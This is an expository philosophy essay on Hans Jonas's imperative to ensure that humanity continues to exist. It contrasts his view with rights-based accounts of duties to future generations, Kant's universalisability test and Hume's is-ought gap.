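# Hans Jonas's Duty to Ensure That Humanity Exists, and Duties Owed to No One

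## Rights, duties and people who may never exist

The duty to ensure that humanity exists is a proposed moral requirement that human beings continue to exist. Its best-known defender is the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993). In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that modern technology gives people power over whether humanity has a future, and that they must use this power to keep humanity in existence. He also held that people who do not yet exist have no right to come into existence, so the living cannot owe this duty to them.

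Two cases show the difficulty. In the first, a government buries toxic waste in cheap drums. The drums rust, and 300 years later the waste reaches the groundwater and poisons the people who drink it. In the second, the present generation ensures that nobody is alive in 300 years. To exclude other wrongs, suppose that everyone freely agrees to have no children and the last people die comfortably in old age, so that no living person is harmed.

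People whose water is poisoned by drums that a government buried before they were born can complain of what the government did. In a world without people, no one is poisoned or deprived and no one's rights are ignored, so no one can complain. A moral theory based only on the rights of future people therefore gives grounds for condemning the ruined world but not the empty one, although the loss in the empty one seems, if anything, larger.

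In a passage that *Harper's* translated in *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (2007), Jonas wrote that later people may accuse their predecessors of causing their misfortune if those predecessors carelessly and avoidably spoiled the world or the human constitution. In his view, they can accuse remote ancestors over the conditions of their existence, although they can hold only their parents to account for the fact that they exist, and only where there is a specific reason to question the parents' right to have a child. But Jonas began by assuming that later people will exist in any event, which is false in the empty world.

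### Duties owed to someone and duties owed to no one

Joel Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), defined having a right as having a claim to something and against someone. If Anna lends Ben 50 euros until Friday, she has a claim to the money and against Ben. Her right consists in Ben's duty to repay her, and philosophers call this kind of right a *claim-right*. Ben's duty is a *directed duty*, one he owes to someone. If he keeps the money, he acts wrongly and also wrongs Anna.

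A *non-directed duty* is owed to no one, so breaking it is wrong even though it wrongs no one. Typical candidates, according to Rowan Cruft's *What are Duties?* (2026), are the duty not to damage unliving nature, such as rock formations, and the duty of general beneficence. On this view, a hiker who knocks the top off a remote stone pillar for fun does something wrong, even though the pillar cannot be wronged and perhaps no person is wronged either. Cruft notes that the category is controversial because some philosophers argue that every duty is owed to someone.

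An agent can owe a duty to one person for the good of another. In an example Cruft takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the British state owes child benefit to parents, and wrongs them if it withholds the money, but the reason for paying is the child's welfare. So a duty that concerns future people, or would benefit them, is not necessarily owed to them.

Perfect and imperfect duties also differ in how much choice they leave. A *perfect duty* fixes what the agent must do, as when Ben must hand over 50 euros on Friday. An *imperfect duty* requires the agent to adopt an end but leaves some choice about when, how and how much to act on it. Giving to charity is the usual example. Anthony Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, points out that such duties are vague. Kant held that people must be beneficent at least some of the time, but it is not obvious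 how often.

Because charity is a stock example of both, "imperfect" and "non-directed" are easy to confuse. They are independent, as the four possible combinations show.

| | Perfect | Imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | Repaying a loan on the agreed day | Showing gratitude to a benefactor |
| **Non-directed** | Never defacing a wild rock formation | Helping people in need, with no one in particular entitled to the help |

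Gratitude is the least familiar example. If a neighbour drives a woman to hospital every week for a winter, she owes thanks to him and nobody else, and she wrongs him if she never shows any. But she may choose when and how to thank him. Cruft adds that it seems mistaken to say that a benefactor has a right to be thanked. If so, gratitude is a directed duty without a matching claim-right.

If Jonas is right, the duty to ensure that humanity exists belongs in the bottom row of the table. This does not settle which column it belongs in, because a non-directed duty, one owed to no one, can be as strict as the duty to repay a loan.

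### Rights that depend on being born

Feinberg's essay contains the standard case against the claim that future people have a right to exist. If they had such a right, the bottom row might seem unnecessary. Feinberg starts from the premise that only a being with interests can have rights, because a being without interests cannot benefit from anything. This rules out rocks and also species. Individual elephants have interests, Feinberg wrote, but the species elephant has none. By the same reasoning, humanity as a species cannot have a right to its own survival.

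Future people pass Feinberg's test. He thought their distance in time was less of an obstacle than our not knowing who they will be, and that this ignorance matters little. Whoever is alive in five centuries will have an interest in fertile soil and clean air, and what people do now can affect that interest. He compared future people to shadowy figures in the distance. Someone who can tell that the figures are human has a duty not to throw bombs in their direction, even without knowing who they are or how many there are.

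Other philosophers have objected that people who do not exist now cannot have anything now, including rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies convincingly that future people will have rights when they exist, that their interests at that time will determine those rights, and that acts today can harm those interests. Burying the drums of waste can therefore violate a right that comes into existence long afterward.

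Feinberg called the rights of future generations contingent because they hold only if those people come to exist. His model was the law's treatment of an unborn child. An unborn child can inherit property, but the inheritance lapses if the child dies before birth, and a child injured in the womb by someone's negligence may sue after birth. In both cases the law protects interests that the child will have if it is born. Protecting those interests is different from recognising a right to be born. Feinberg could find no interest to support such a right, since someone who never exists has no interest in existing.

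Feinberg tested the position on an example close to the empty world described above. He imagined all human beings agreeing never to have children again, perhaps because they had converted to an ascetic religion that required everyone to abstain from sex. Nobody could protest on behalf of future generations, because no future generation would ever exist to be wronged. He tentatively concluded that the suicide of the species would be deplorable and "a deeply moving tragedy", but that it would violate no one's rights.

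Jonas agreed that a being has no rights, including a right to exist, until it exists. But he went further than Feinberg and held that the pact would be forbidden, which Feinberg's conclusion does not rule out. In the same essay, Feinberg allowed that there may be duties to keep irreversibly unconscious patients alive, although in his view these could not be duties to the patients, who no longer have interests. So he accepted that a duty could concern a being without being owed to it. However, the reasons he suggested for such duties were the feelings of other people and the cultivation of humane habits, and these may have little force in a world where everyone has willingly joined the pact. Calling an outcome a tragedy is also a weaker claim than saying that people have a duty to prevent it, so Jonas needed a further argument to establish that duty.

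### The non-identity problem

The non-identity problem casts doubt even on the poisoned people's complaint. Who comes to exist depends on which sperm meets which egg, so conceiving even a moment later would very probably produce a different child. A large public decision, such as how to dispose of waste, changes where people live and work, whom they meet and when they conceive. After 300 years, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to shape the problem, imagined a community that uses up its resources. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, *The Nonidentity Problem*, people live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse. Yet if the later people's lives are still worth living, they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, because otherwise they would not have existed. Anyone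 who believes that what is bad must be bad for someone must then conclude that the community did nothing wrong. A few philosophers, among them David Boonin, accept conclusions of this kind. Many others have given up the belief and judge outcomes by, for instance, total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. A third group keeps the belief but redefines harm, so that an act can harm a person by leaving her below a decent level of life, even if she would not have existed without it.

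If people are harmed when they fall below a decent level, the poisoned people have a complaint after all. Their water makes them ill, and it does not matter that a safer policy would have led to different people being born. This account of harm helps explain how an act can wrong people who would never have lived without it, but it does not help with the empty world, where there is no one to wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this limit for the rights-based view it sets out, on which justice requires that everyone have enough. Such a view may give no reason to prefer a future full of people living far above the decent level to a future with no people.

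Adding up total wellbeing does give a reason to ensure that humanity exists, since an empty world has a total of zero. But it also leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members live very well. And the reason it gives is no longer based on what anyone owes to future people.

### Duties with an "if" in front

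Pranay Sanklecha traced the problem to the form of theories of justice between generations. *Our obligations to future generations* (2017), his article on the limits of such theories, argues that they take as settled whether there will be future people, how many there will be and who they will be. Their duties have the form "if there will be people, then we owe them this", where "this" may be clean water, a stable climate or working institutions. An agent can comply with such a duty either by providing what it requires or by making sure that there are no future people, just as a host who has promised to cook for any guest who comes breaks no promise by inviting nobody.

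For most conditional duties this is not a problem, because something else settles whether the condition holds. But the people who bear duties to future generations also decide whether those generations will exist. Whether there should be people is then itself an ethical question, and Sanklecha claims that theories of justice between generations cannot answer it. He called the missing inquiry the "ethics of metaphysics". The conditional duties may still be true and very demanding, but his argument shows that no number of them adds up to a duty to make the condition true. A defender of such a theory could add a duty to ensure that there is justice in the world at all, but this new premise would need its own defence.

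John Rawls's theory of justice, the most influential modern one, has the same form. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and for justice over time he added that they do not know which generation they belong to. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he assumed that they care about their descendants and would therefore agree to save for them. Tiarsmith objects that Rawls could derive the duty to save only by presupposing that future generations ought to come into being. This objection is too strong, because people can care about the grandchildren they expect to have without believing in a duty to ensure that they exist. Rawls also later dropped the assumption that people care about their descendants, and asked instead what savings principle each generation would want all earlier ones to have followed. A weaker objection does hold against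 both versions, which is that Rawls uses the savings principle to determine how much each generation must pass on to the next, but assumes that there will be a next one.

Conditional duties of this sort also appear in human rights documents. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), drafted by a group of experts chaired by Sandy Liebenberg, define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". They list the pollution of ecosystems among the violations of these generations' rights, so they cover the buried waste. They also state that nothing in them recognises a right of embryos or fetuses to be born, or an obligation on any individual to give birth. *Fetal and Abortion Rights Under the Maastricht Principles* (2025) notes that the Principles are not legally binding, and argues that denying protection to the unborn defeats the document's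 own purpose. The definition matters more for the empty world than the clause on birth does, because if no one will exist, there are no future generations in the document's sense, and no one whose rights a state could violate by bringing that about.

In practice the gap is narrower than this suggests. The Maastricht Principles require strong precaution against conduct that threatens irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life. Most things that could end humanity could also leave survivors in a wrecked world, and a state that runs such a risk endangers those survivors' rights. Rights would therefore rule out much of what Jonas feared, but the objection would rest on the people who might survive, so it would weaken as the chance of survivors fell.

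Tiarsmith draws a more disturbing conclusion. Suppose the damage is already done, and anyone born from now on will live in conditions bad enough to count as a harm. If our only duty is to avoid harming future people, the way to fulfil it is to ensure that no one else is born. The theory then recommends an empty world, where before it seemed only to have no implications for one. This conclusion depends on there being no opposing duty, and a duty to ensure that humanity exists would be one.

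Jonas concluded that the principle he was looking for had to be "independent of any idea of a right", a phrase that *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes from his book. It also had to be independent of reciprocity, since people who do not yet exist can give nothing in return. He held that the living, strictly speaking, answer to the "Idea of Man", meaning the kind of being that can bear responsibility, rather than to any future individual.

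## What Jonas's imperative commands

Jonas published his imperative before he could justify it. He presented it in September 1972 in the lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, at a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles. Towards the end he admitted that he was stuck, because modern science had given people new powers but had also worn away the foundations for any rules on how to use them. The journal *Social Research* printed the lecture in 1973, and Jonas reworked it as the opening chapter of *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979). In the preface he explained that he had returned to German after decades of writing in English because English still took him two or three times as long and he was in his seventies. The English edition followed in 1984, with the imperative in the section "Old and New Imperatives".

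### What earlier ethics took for granted

Jonas began the lecture with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at human beings, who cross the winter sea, net fish and plough the soil. But it also calls the Earth deathless and unwearied, so the ploughing does no lasting damage. Jonas took the chorus to express what people had always believed, that nature would survive whatever they did to it, and so right and wrong concerned only what they did to one another.

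Jonas thought that all earlier ethics shared three unstated assumptions: the human condition never changes, the human good is therefore easy to identify, and human action has a short reach, so responsibility does too. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means both fit this pattern, since the agent and the person affected are alive at the same time. No rule required people to ensure that there would be human beings, because they took humanity's existence for granted.

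Jonas's claim is historically overstated. In his own preface, he names Marxism as an existing ethics with a view of the global future. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick also wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the worst crime conceivable, though he saw no danger of it happening. A weaker and more plausible claim is that hardly anyone before the twentieth century had to treat humanity's survival as a practical question.

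Jonas held that technology had changed this. Its effects now spread across the globe and over centuries, and many of them are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later people act in circumstances that the first users never faced, and past experience is a poor guide. In the extreme case, this accumulation destroys the conditions on which it depends. People's ability to make things also grows faster than their ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to seek knowledge on the scale of their power and, where they cannot get it, to treat their ignorance as a reason for restraint.

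Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once used in refrigerators, show most of these features. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous coolants, and no single refrigerator did noticeable harm. More than forty years later, other chemists worked out that the gases, which last for decades in the atmosphere, could destroy the ozone layer.

Tiarsmith, following Jonas, explains that harm of this kind also differs from nuclear war. It comes from the combined effects of farming, heating and transport, which nobody decides to bring about and which people cannot stop without changing how they live. A nuclear war, by contrast, starts only if somebody decides to start it, and states could give up their weapons without anyone having to live differently. Jonas therefore wanted a rule that also covered the peaceful, everyday use of technology, which a ban on certain weapons would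 not do.

### The four formulations

Jonas worded the imperative in four ways, one after another:

- People must act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". This sets two conditions: human life must continue, and it must be of a certain kind.
- Put negatively, the effects must not be "destructive of the future possibility of such life". No generation can guarantee that human life will continue, since an asteroid or a later generation might end it. But each generation can refrain from making its continuation impossible.
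- "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." This version protects what human life depends on, such as soil, water and a tolerable climate. People can break it long before anyone dies. The word "indefinite" also means that no generation may decide that humanity has lasted long enough.
- In their present choices, people must "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will". This version governs aims as well as effects, so that the human future becomes something people intend to protect.

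These four versions are not equivalent, though Jonas treated them as if they were. The version about conditions omits the word "genuine", so on its own it would permit a future in which humans survived in a degraded form. The version about wholeness excludes such a future, but it presupposes survival without mentioning it.

The wording also changed between the lecture and the book. *Hans Jonas*, a teaching handout of excerpts from the German text, shows that Jonas added "on earth" to the positive version and replaced "compromise" with a verb that means "endanger". Someone can endanger a thing without damaging it, so the German version more clearly forbids risking damage. Read literally, "on earth" means that survival on another planet would not be enough, though nothing in Jonas's reasons seems to require that.

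A narrower version, which Tiarsmith counts as the first formulation, appears in an essay on economics in Jonas's *Philosophical Essays* (1974). It forbids actions that would destroy the possibility of future economic life. Jonas argued that economies exist for two biological reasons: human bodies need constant supplies, and people have children, whose needs continue after their parents die. He concluded that economics should recognise responsibility for descendants as well as self-interest. Tiarsmith replies with the case of twenty male sailors shipwrecked on an island, who could divide up the land and trade with one another although none of them could have children there. This is a good objection, because if an economy can exist without any prospect of descendants, the nature of economic life cannot show that there must be descendants.

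### Anders and Jaspers on the atomic bomb

Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, argues that Günther Anders, a German philosopher and friend of Jonas, adapted Kant's ethics to dangerous technology before Jonas did. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956; roughly, "the obsolescence of human beings"), Anders wrote that what people could make had overtaken what they could imagine. They could build a hydrogen bomb without being able to picture or feel what it would do. Anders called this gap the "Promethean differential" and thought that people had a duty to train their imagination until it matched their power, and to face the fear that came with it.

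Anders's own imperative was to possess only things "whose maxims of action could also become maxims of your own actions". A maxim is a rule someone acts on. A hydrogen bomb kills everyone within range, and no decent person could adopt that as a rule, so nobody should own one.

The philosopher Karl Jaspers gave a radio lecture on the atomic bomb in the same year and later expanded it into a book. He trusted in reason and political action, and set out five principles for world peace. Grelz considers it unlikely that Jaspers took his idea of responsibility from Anders. She found no evidence that Jaspers had read Anders's book, and Anders strongly disliked what Jaspers wrote about the bomb. She adds that Jaspers had written of humanity's impending annihilation as early as 1930, so it is less clear that Anders came first than the publication dates suggest.

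The evidence that Anders influenced Jonas is better. The two had been friends since they met in a seminar in Freiburg in the 1920s. Letters in the Jonas archive show that, before *Philosophical Essays* came out, Jonas apologised to Anders for coming too close to his arguments. Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas the way a son is proud of his father.

The apology shows that Jonas saw the overlap, but not that he took his imperative from Anders. The two rules also protect different things. Anders feared the end of humanity as much as Jonas did, but his rule forbids owning certain things and does not command that human beings exist. Anders also denied that human beings have any universal essence, whereas Jonas's phrase "genuine human life" implies that they have something essential that they could lose.

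### Why Kant's test does not forbid the end of humanity

A maxim passes Kant's universal law test only if the person acting on it could will that everyone do the same. Suppose someone wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing she never will. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and she could not get the money that way. Her maxim fails the test because her plan depends on other people not acting as she does.

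If every generation adopted the maxim "We will use up whatever improves our lives, even if nobody can live after us," the first generation with enough power to carry it out would also be the last. But its members would get the better life they wanted, so nothing would defeat their plan. The practice would end, but that would not make it contradictory. The same is true of the pact in which everyone agrees to have no children.

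Jonas concluded that there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity will one day end, or in the idea of securing the happiness of the living through the non-existence of later people. He added that sacrificing the present for the future is just as consistent, so Kant's test would not rule that out either. Whether the series of generations continues or stops makes no difference to logical consistency. Kant's test assumes a community of rational agents and determines which rules they could all follow, not whether such a community should exist. It therefore has the same limitation as the conditional duties that Sanklecha criticised.

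A Kantian could reply that Jonas describes the test too narrowly. Kant thought that a maxim could also fail because nobody could consistently *will* it as a universal law, even if a world that followed it is conceivable. His example was a man who refuses to help anyone. A world where everyone refuses is possible, but the man cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. This version of the test might condemn a last generation that grew old with no one to look after it. But in the pact described earlier, the last people die in comfort, and they may want nothing that depends on having successors. A Kantian could add that every rational being necessarily wills that rational beings exist in the future. That would rule out the pact, but only by assuming much of what Jonas was trying to prove. His claim therefore survives the objection, at least for people who are content to be the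 last.

Jonas conceded that people can break his imperative without contradicting themselves, so he needed another basis for it. He also changed what is tested. Kant asks whether a driver could will that everyone drive, regardless of how many people actually do. Jonas's test concerns the real effects of what people do together, such as what will happen over the next few centuries because a billion people drive, so he addressed it to public policy more than to private conduct.

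He nevertheless kept Kant's word "categorical". Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which bind a person only if she wants a certain end, from categorical ones, which bind her whatever she wants. In Jonas's 1979 book (*Pryntsyp vidpovidalnosti* in Ukrainian), duties of the form "if there will be people, we owe them this" count as hypothetical. The command that there be people is categorical, and Jonas claimed that it was the only imperative that fully deserved the name. This stretches Kant's distinction. "If you have made a promise, keep it" also begins with a condition, but Kant would call it categorical because it binds people whether or not they want to keep their promises. Duties to future people can be categorical in that sense too. Jonas's imperative differs from them because nobody can escape it by preventing future people from existing.

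According to the lecture, the series of generations ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness, and even if immorality outweighs morality. No calculation of welfare could support this command, and Jonas concluded that its foundation had to be metaphysical. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas looked for that foundation in the claim that being is objectively preferable to nothingness.

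### Existence first, then essence

The imperative contains two duties. The *duty of existence* requires that there be human beings in the future, and the *duty of essence* requires that they remain capable of freedom and responsibility. In *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, Theis (2019) observes that readers have responded most to Jonas's ideas about the existence of future generations and the preservation of nature. The duty of essence is easier to overlook, but Jonas gives it equal weight in the preface to *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where he writes that both physical survival and the integrity of the human essence are at stake.

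Jonas explained how the two duties are related in a section called "The Duty to Ensure a Future". He began with the simpler idea that people must avoid giving later generations grounds for complaint. He thought this might be enough in practice, but that it failed as a theory for two reasons.

The first reason concerns a conscientious pessimist. During the Hitler years, Jonas had often heard emigrant couples say that people should not bring children into such a world. Someone who expects terrible conditions might reason similarly about humanity as a whole and conclude that it would be better to have no descendants. The pessimist makes the existence of future people depend on the conditions they can expect. Jonas argued instead that because there must be future people, those alive now must secure the conditions that future people need.

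The second reason, which Jonas considered decisive, is that badly damaged people may not complain. Suppose technology turns our descendants into creatures who have lost their dignity and their sense of what human beings are for, but who accept their condition and even enjoy it. If the wrong consisted only in their complaints, there would be no wrong. Jonas argued that their silence should appall us, and that we would have to make the complaint ourselves.

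Jonas therefore argued that people should protect their descendants' capacity for duty before their happiness. Ideas of happiness vary, and an earlier generation with enough power over its descendants can shape what makes them happy. It could satisfy their wishes by making sure that they wished for very little. Jonas thought that nobody creates duty in this way and that it binds earlier and later generations alike. He therefore considered it a worse crime to make later people incapable of duty than to frustrate their wishes. He did not think that their consent mattered either. He wrote that we would not ask future people whether they wanted the burden of responsibility, even if we could.

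A defender of rights could object that Jonas dismisses the contented victims' claim too quickly. A slave who has learned to love his master is still wronged, and his rights do not depend on whether he complains. This objection works for people who had the capacity for freedom and lost it, but it is weaker for people who never had it because their ancestors altered them before conception. On Feinberg's view, rights protect interests, and it is hard to say what interest such people have in being able to govern themselves. Jonas's duty does not depend on their having such an interest. However, our horror at the thought of these people shows only that we care about more than contentment, not that we have a duty to prevent their existence.

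The duty of existence comes first because the duty of essence follows from it. In Jonas's view, the reason there must be human beings also determines what they must be like, and no way of life is acceptable if it defeats that reason. The reason is that human beings can bear responsibility. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* quotes his statement that the first object of all responsibility is "the possibility of there being responsibility in the world". A population that had permanently lost the capacity for responsibility would technically satisfy the duty of existence but not fulfil its purpose, so Jonas does not treat the quality of survival as optional.

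This also helps explain the word "genuine". Genuine human life need not be happy or good. In the book's preface, Jonas described his aim as protecting human beings in the ambiguity of their freedom, which no change of circumstances can remove. People who can take responsibility can also refuse it. A town full of liars still contains genuine human life, because each of them could have told the truth.

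A harder case is the lecture's example of medicine abolishing death. People would also have to stop having children, so no one would be seeing the world for the first time. Jonas feared that humanity might lose its spontaneity, although he said he was raising a question, not passing judgment. But people who lived forever could still make promises and answer for what they did, so their lives would count as genuine if that requires only the capacity for responsibility. If spontaneity and fresh beginnings are also necessary, "genuine" means more than Jonas's argument from responsibility can establish. In *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being*, de Oliveira (2025) presents preserving the human image as a central task of Jonas's ethics. He also points out that those who hope to perfect human beings through biotechnology have no such image to guide them.

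### Answering to the idea of Man

For Jonas, being responsible to the *idea of Man* means making sure that human beings always exist. He compared this idea with the concept of God in the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. The idea of Man cannot guarantee that human beings exist, because they could disappear. Jonas held that it requires them to exist, and that this requirement becomes a duty for people once they have the power to prevent human existence.

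The duty is still non-directed, although the phrase "responsible to" may suggest that people owe it to the idea. An idea has no interests, and nobody can wrong it.

The duty avoids several difficulties about future individuals. A different policy would lead to different people being born, but this does not affect the duty, because any people capable of responsibility would be examples of the kind. The duty also does not favour the largest possible population. Ten million people with a secure future would satisfy it as fully as ten billion, so it does not lead to the repugnant conclusion.

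The rights of future people still count, but Jonas derived them from the duty to ensure that humanity exists. Because there must be people, those alive now may bring children into the world without asking them. Having done so, they owe these children and later generations the conditions for a life with dignity. Ordinary concerns such as fairness and compassion then apply, as does the duty to give later people a chance of happiness.

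### A policy that ends humanity and a policy that changes it

Suppose every government approves a cheap pesticide that greatly increases harvests. It harms no one now alive, but it builds up in soil and in human bodies, and after five generations nobody will be able to have children. The last people will be well fed and will die in old age.

All four formulations count against this policy, because it ends human life and with it any possibility of genuine human life. The policy violates the imperative from the day it begins to destroy human fertility, even though the last person will not die for more than a century. If only one small country used the pesticide and its effects stayed there, the government would do a terrible wrong to its people, but it would not violate the duty of existence, because humanity would continue.

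Suppose governments agree on a genetic change that parents pass on to their children. It makes people cheerful and healthy, and violence almost disappears. It also leaves them unable to question an instruction or hold themselves to their own decisions. The population remains stable, and nobody wants to reverse the change.

This policy satisfies at least the letter of the duty of existence, and it does not obviously break the rule against compromising the conditions for humanity's continuation. But it does break the versions of the imperative that mention "genuine" life and the "wholeness of Man". Its victims would be like the contented descendants Jonas imagined, and neither their happiness nor their lack of complaint would excuse it.

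Jonas discussed similar but less extreme cases in the lecture. He asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them willing to learn, and whether doctors should use electrical brain stimulation to suppress aggression. He accepted that relieving psychiatric patients' symptoms was clearly good, but thought it was a short step from relieving patients to relieving society of people it found difficult. Jonas argued that even with consent and without side effects, such methods diminish human dignity and move people from "responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems".

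This objection covers more than the imperative does. A school that drugged its pupils for a year might wrong them badly, but it would not threaten the future of genuine human life. The imperative applies if such treatment becomes universal and permanent, or if many small uses add up to the same result. Jonas admitted that the lines were not easy to draw, and the imperative sets no threshold for when the change becomes too great. The genetic policy lies well beyond that point. Unlike the pesticide, which would leave no later generation, the policy might in principle be reversed, but only if some members of a later generation could still want to reverse it.

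## How Jonas derives the duty from the purposes of living things

Jonas had to find something about human beings that makes it right for them to exist whether or not anyone wants them to. Otherwise he could not condemn a pact in which everyone freely agrees to have no children. If humanity had value only because people valued it, that value would disappear once the last people stopped caring, and they would do nothing wrong by letting humanity die out.

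He thought that most modern thinkers had made such an answer impossible. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes divided the world into minds and matter. Matter followed mechanical laws and had no purposes, while human beings had minds and so kept a worth of their own. Darwin made this division hard to defend, because people descend from other animals. As Tiarsmith reconstructs Jonas's history, thinkers after Darwin dropped the division but still saw nature as purposeless, and now counted human beings as part of it. In his 1972 lecture, Jonas complained that science had left nature without "any dignity of ends". Value could then come only from people's choices. But Jonas argued that a value cannot bind someone who has merely chosen it, just as a bedtime cannot bind a man who sets it himself and can always excuse himself from it.

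Jonas reasoned from Darwin's theory that if creatures with purposes evolved from simpler organisms, then purposes are part of nature, and value might be too.

### The argument in six steps

Jonas spread his argument over several chapters of the 1979 book and did not number its premises. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Living things have purposes of their own.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good-in-itself, which means that its goodness does not depend on anyone's wanting or choosing it.
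3. Whatever is good-in-itself ought to exist.
4. When something that ought to exist is vulnerable, anyone with power over it has a duty to protect it.
5. Human beings have the capacity for purpose in its highest form, and only they can bear responsibility, so humanity is the first thing they must protect.
6. Modern technology gives human beings power over whether humanity continues to exist.

Jonas concluded that human beings have a duty to ensure that humanity exists.

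The sixth step is the easiest to accept, and the other five need more defence. Tiarsmith points out that any earlier generation could have ended humanity by having no children, so this power is older than technology. Technology added the possibility of ending humanity by accident.

### Hammers, clocks and courts

To explain what it means to have a purpose, Jonas started with things people make. A hammer is for driving nails and a clock is for telling the time, and nobody understands what these things are without knowing what they are for. But a stick that someone uses to pull a friend out of the mud has that purpose only while he is pulling.

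Telling the time is part of what a clock is, so people can judge a clock by how well it does this. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock, even for someone who wishes that nobody had invented clocks. But the purpose comes from the clockmaker, who wanted a way to tell the time, and does not belong to the clock, which has no wants. This comparison does not settle whether a more complicated machine could have purposes of its own.

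A court of law is also a human invention, and its purpose is to administer justice. Unlike the cogs in a clock, judges know what the court is for and, if they are honest, try to achieve it. Jonas therefore held that a court has its purpose in the full sense. Tiarsmith infers that people can be responsible for a court in a way they cannot be for a clock.

This inference goes too far. Members of a criminal gang may share its purpose as wholeheartedly as judges share a court's, yet it seems odd to conclude that gangs are good-in-themselves. A simpler explanation is that courts and gangs both get their purposes from the people in them.

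Jonas then turned to living bodies. A woman walking to a shop uses her legs much as she would use a bicycle, but the legs are part of her and the purpose is hers. It is harder to see a purpose in digestion, because nobody decides to digest and a stomach has no wishes. Still, the stomach helps keep an animal alive, and no maker gave the animal the purpose of staying alive.

Jonas's main evidence for purposes of this kind was metabolism. A stone remains the same stone by keeping its matter, while a plant or animal must constantly replace its matter or die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom" because an organism does not depend on any particular bit of matter but always needs more. Farrell (2010), in *Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, defends Jonas and explains that, on his view, living things have a purpose even though nobody designed them for one, since each acts to survive and thrive.

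A sceptic can accept these facts and still deny that simple organisms have purposes. A bacterium swims towards sugar because molecules on its surface react to the sugar and change how its tail-like filaments turn. Natural selection explains why such bacteria are common. Jonas replied that people know from experience that they have purposes. Since humans evolved from simpler organisms, he thought something like purpose, and even a faint inner life, must go back to the beginning of life.

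The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* supports Jonas by arguing that mental activity has organic roots, so it is not plausible that mind entered nature from somewhere else. This is a good reason to reject Descartes's division, but it does not show that bacteria have purposes, because organisms can evolve traits that their distant ancestors lacked, as birds evolved flight.

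To establish a duty to ensure that humanity exists, Jonas needs only people, not bacteria, to have purposes, and hardly anyone denies that people do. A modest version of the first step also holds for every organism, since things can be good or bad for it. Drought is bad for an oak itself, whereas rust on a clock is bad only for the clock's owner. Jonas wanted the stronger claim that all organisms have purposes because value might then exist throughout living nature, independently of human choices.

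### Is the capacity for purpose good-in-itself?

Jonas accepted that many particular purposes are bad. He claimed only that the capacity to have purposes is good-in-itself, and he called this an axiom. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he wrote that purpose is "its own accreditation within being". He did not think he could prove this, but he argued that anyone who denied it would fall into a paradox.

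Jonas's example was the doctrine of nirvana, which he took to teach that having purposes is worthless and becoming free of them is valuable. A person who accepts this doctrine will try to become free of purposes. But that is itself a purpose, so she relies on the capacity she calls worthless.

This shows less than Jonas needed. A woman has to be awake to take a sleeping pill, but it does not follow that she values being awake for its own sake. Similarly, someone may use her capacity for purpose as a means of losing it. The paradox also does not affect a person who says that purposes have only the value creatures give them and who happily goes on pursuing her own. Finally, the paradox cannot show that an empty universe would be worse than ours, because such a universe would contain nobody to hold the paradoxical view.

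Jonas also compared existence with nothingness, in an argument that *Responsibility to Others in the Future* reconstructs. Only something that exists can have value, and Jonas held that the mere possibility of value is itself a value, "the value of all values", which makes existence preferable to nothingness. But bad things also have to exist to be bad, so a pessimist could argue just as well that the mere possibility of evil is an evil, and that nothingness is better because it excludes it. Jonas gave no independent reason for counting one possibility and not the other.

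### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. Many later philosophers took this as a rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Jonas seems to break the rule, because he starts with facts about organisms and ends with a duty.

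He replied that the rule assumes nature is free of value. If philosophers define nature that way, their conclusion that it contains no value merely repeats the definition. Jonas argued that this view of nature is itself metaphysical. It has helped scientists to predict and control things, but its usefulness does not show that it is complete.

This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that science has discovered that nature has no value. But Hume's point is about logic, and Tiarsmith rightly says that it does not depend on any particular view of what exists. An argument for a conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what is good or what ought to be.

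Jonas's argument meets this requirement, because its second step says that something is good and its third connects goodness with "ought". But Hume's gap lies between the first two steps, because Jonas cannot derive the second from the first. An animal's struggle to survive may show that the animal treats its life as good, but not that its life is good in a way that gives anyone else a reason to protect it.

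Some of Jonas's defenders think that biology can close this gap. Morris (2013), in *Hans Jonas's Ethic of Responsibility*, stresses Jonas's close study of living things as the bridge between "is" and "ought". Farrell argues that theories based only on principles, such as Kant's, leave people without goals, and that understanding human beings as living things can supply those goals.

Biology can support judgments about what is good or bad for an organism. A drought is bad for an oak, for example, because the oak needs water. But such judgments don't establish a duty to provide what an organism needs. A warm gut is good for a tapeworm, and nobody has a duty to provide one. Jonas's argument requires that the organism be good in itself, which doesn't follow from knowing what is good *for* it.

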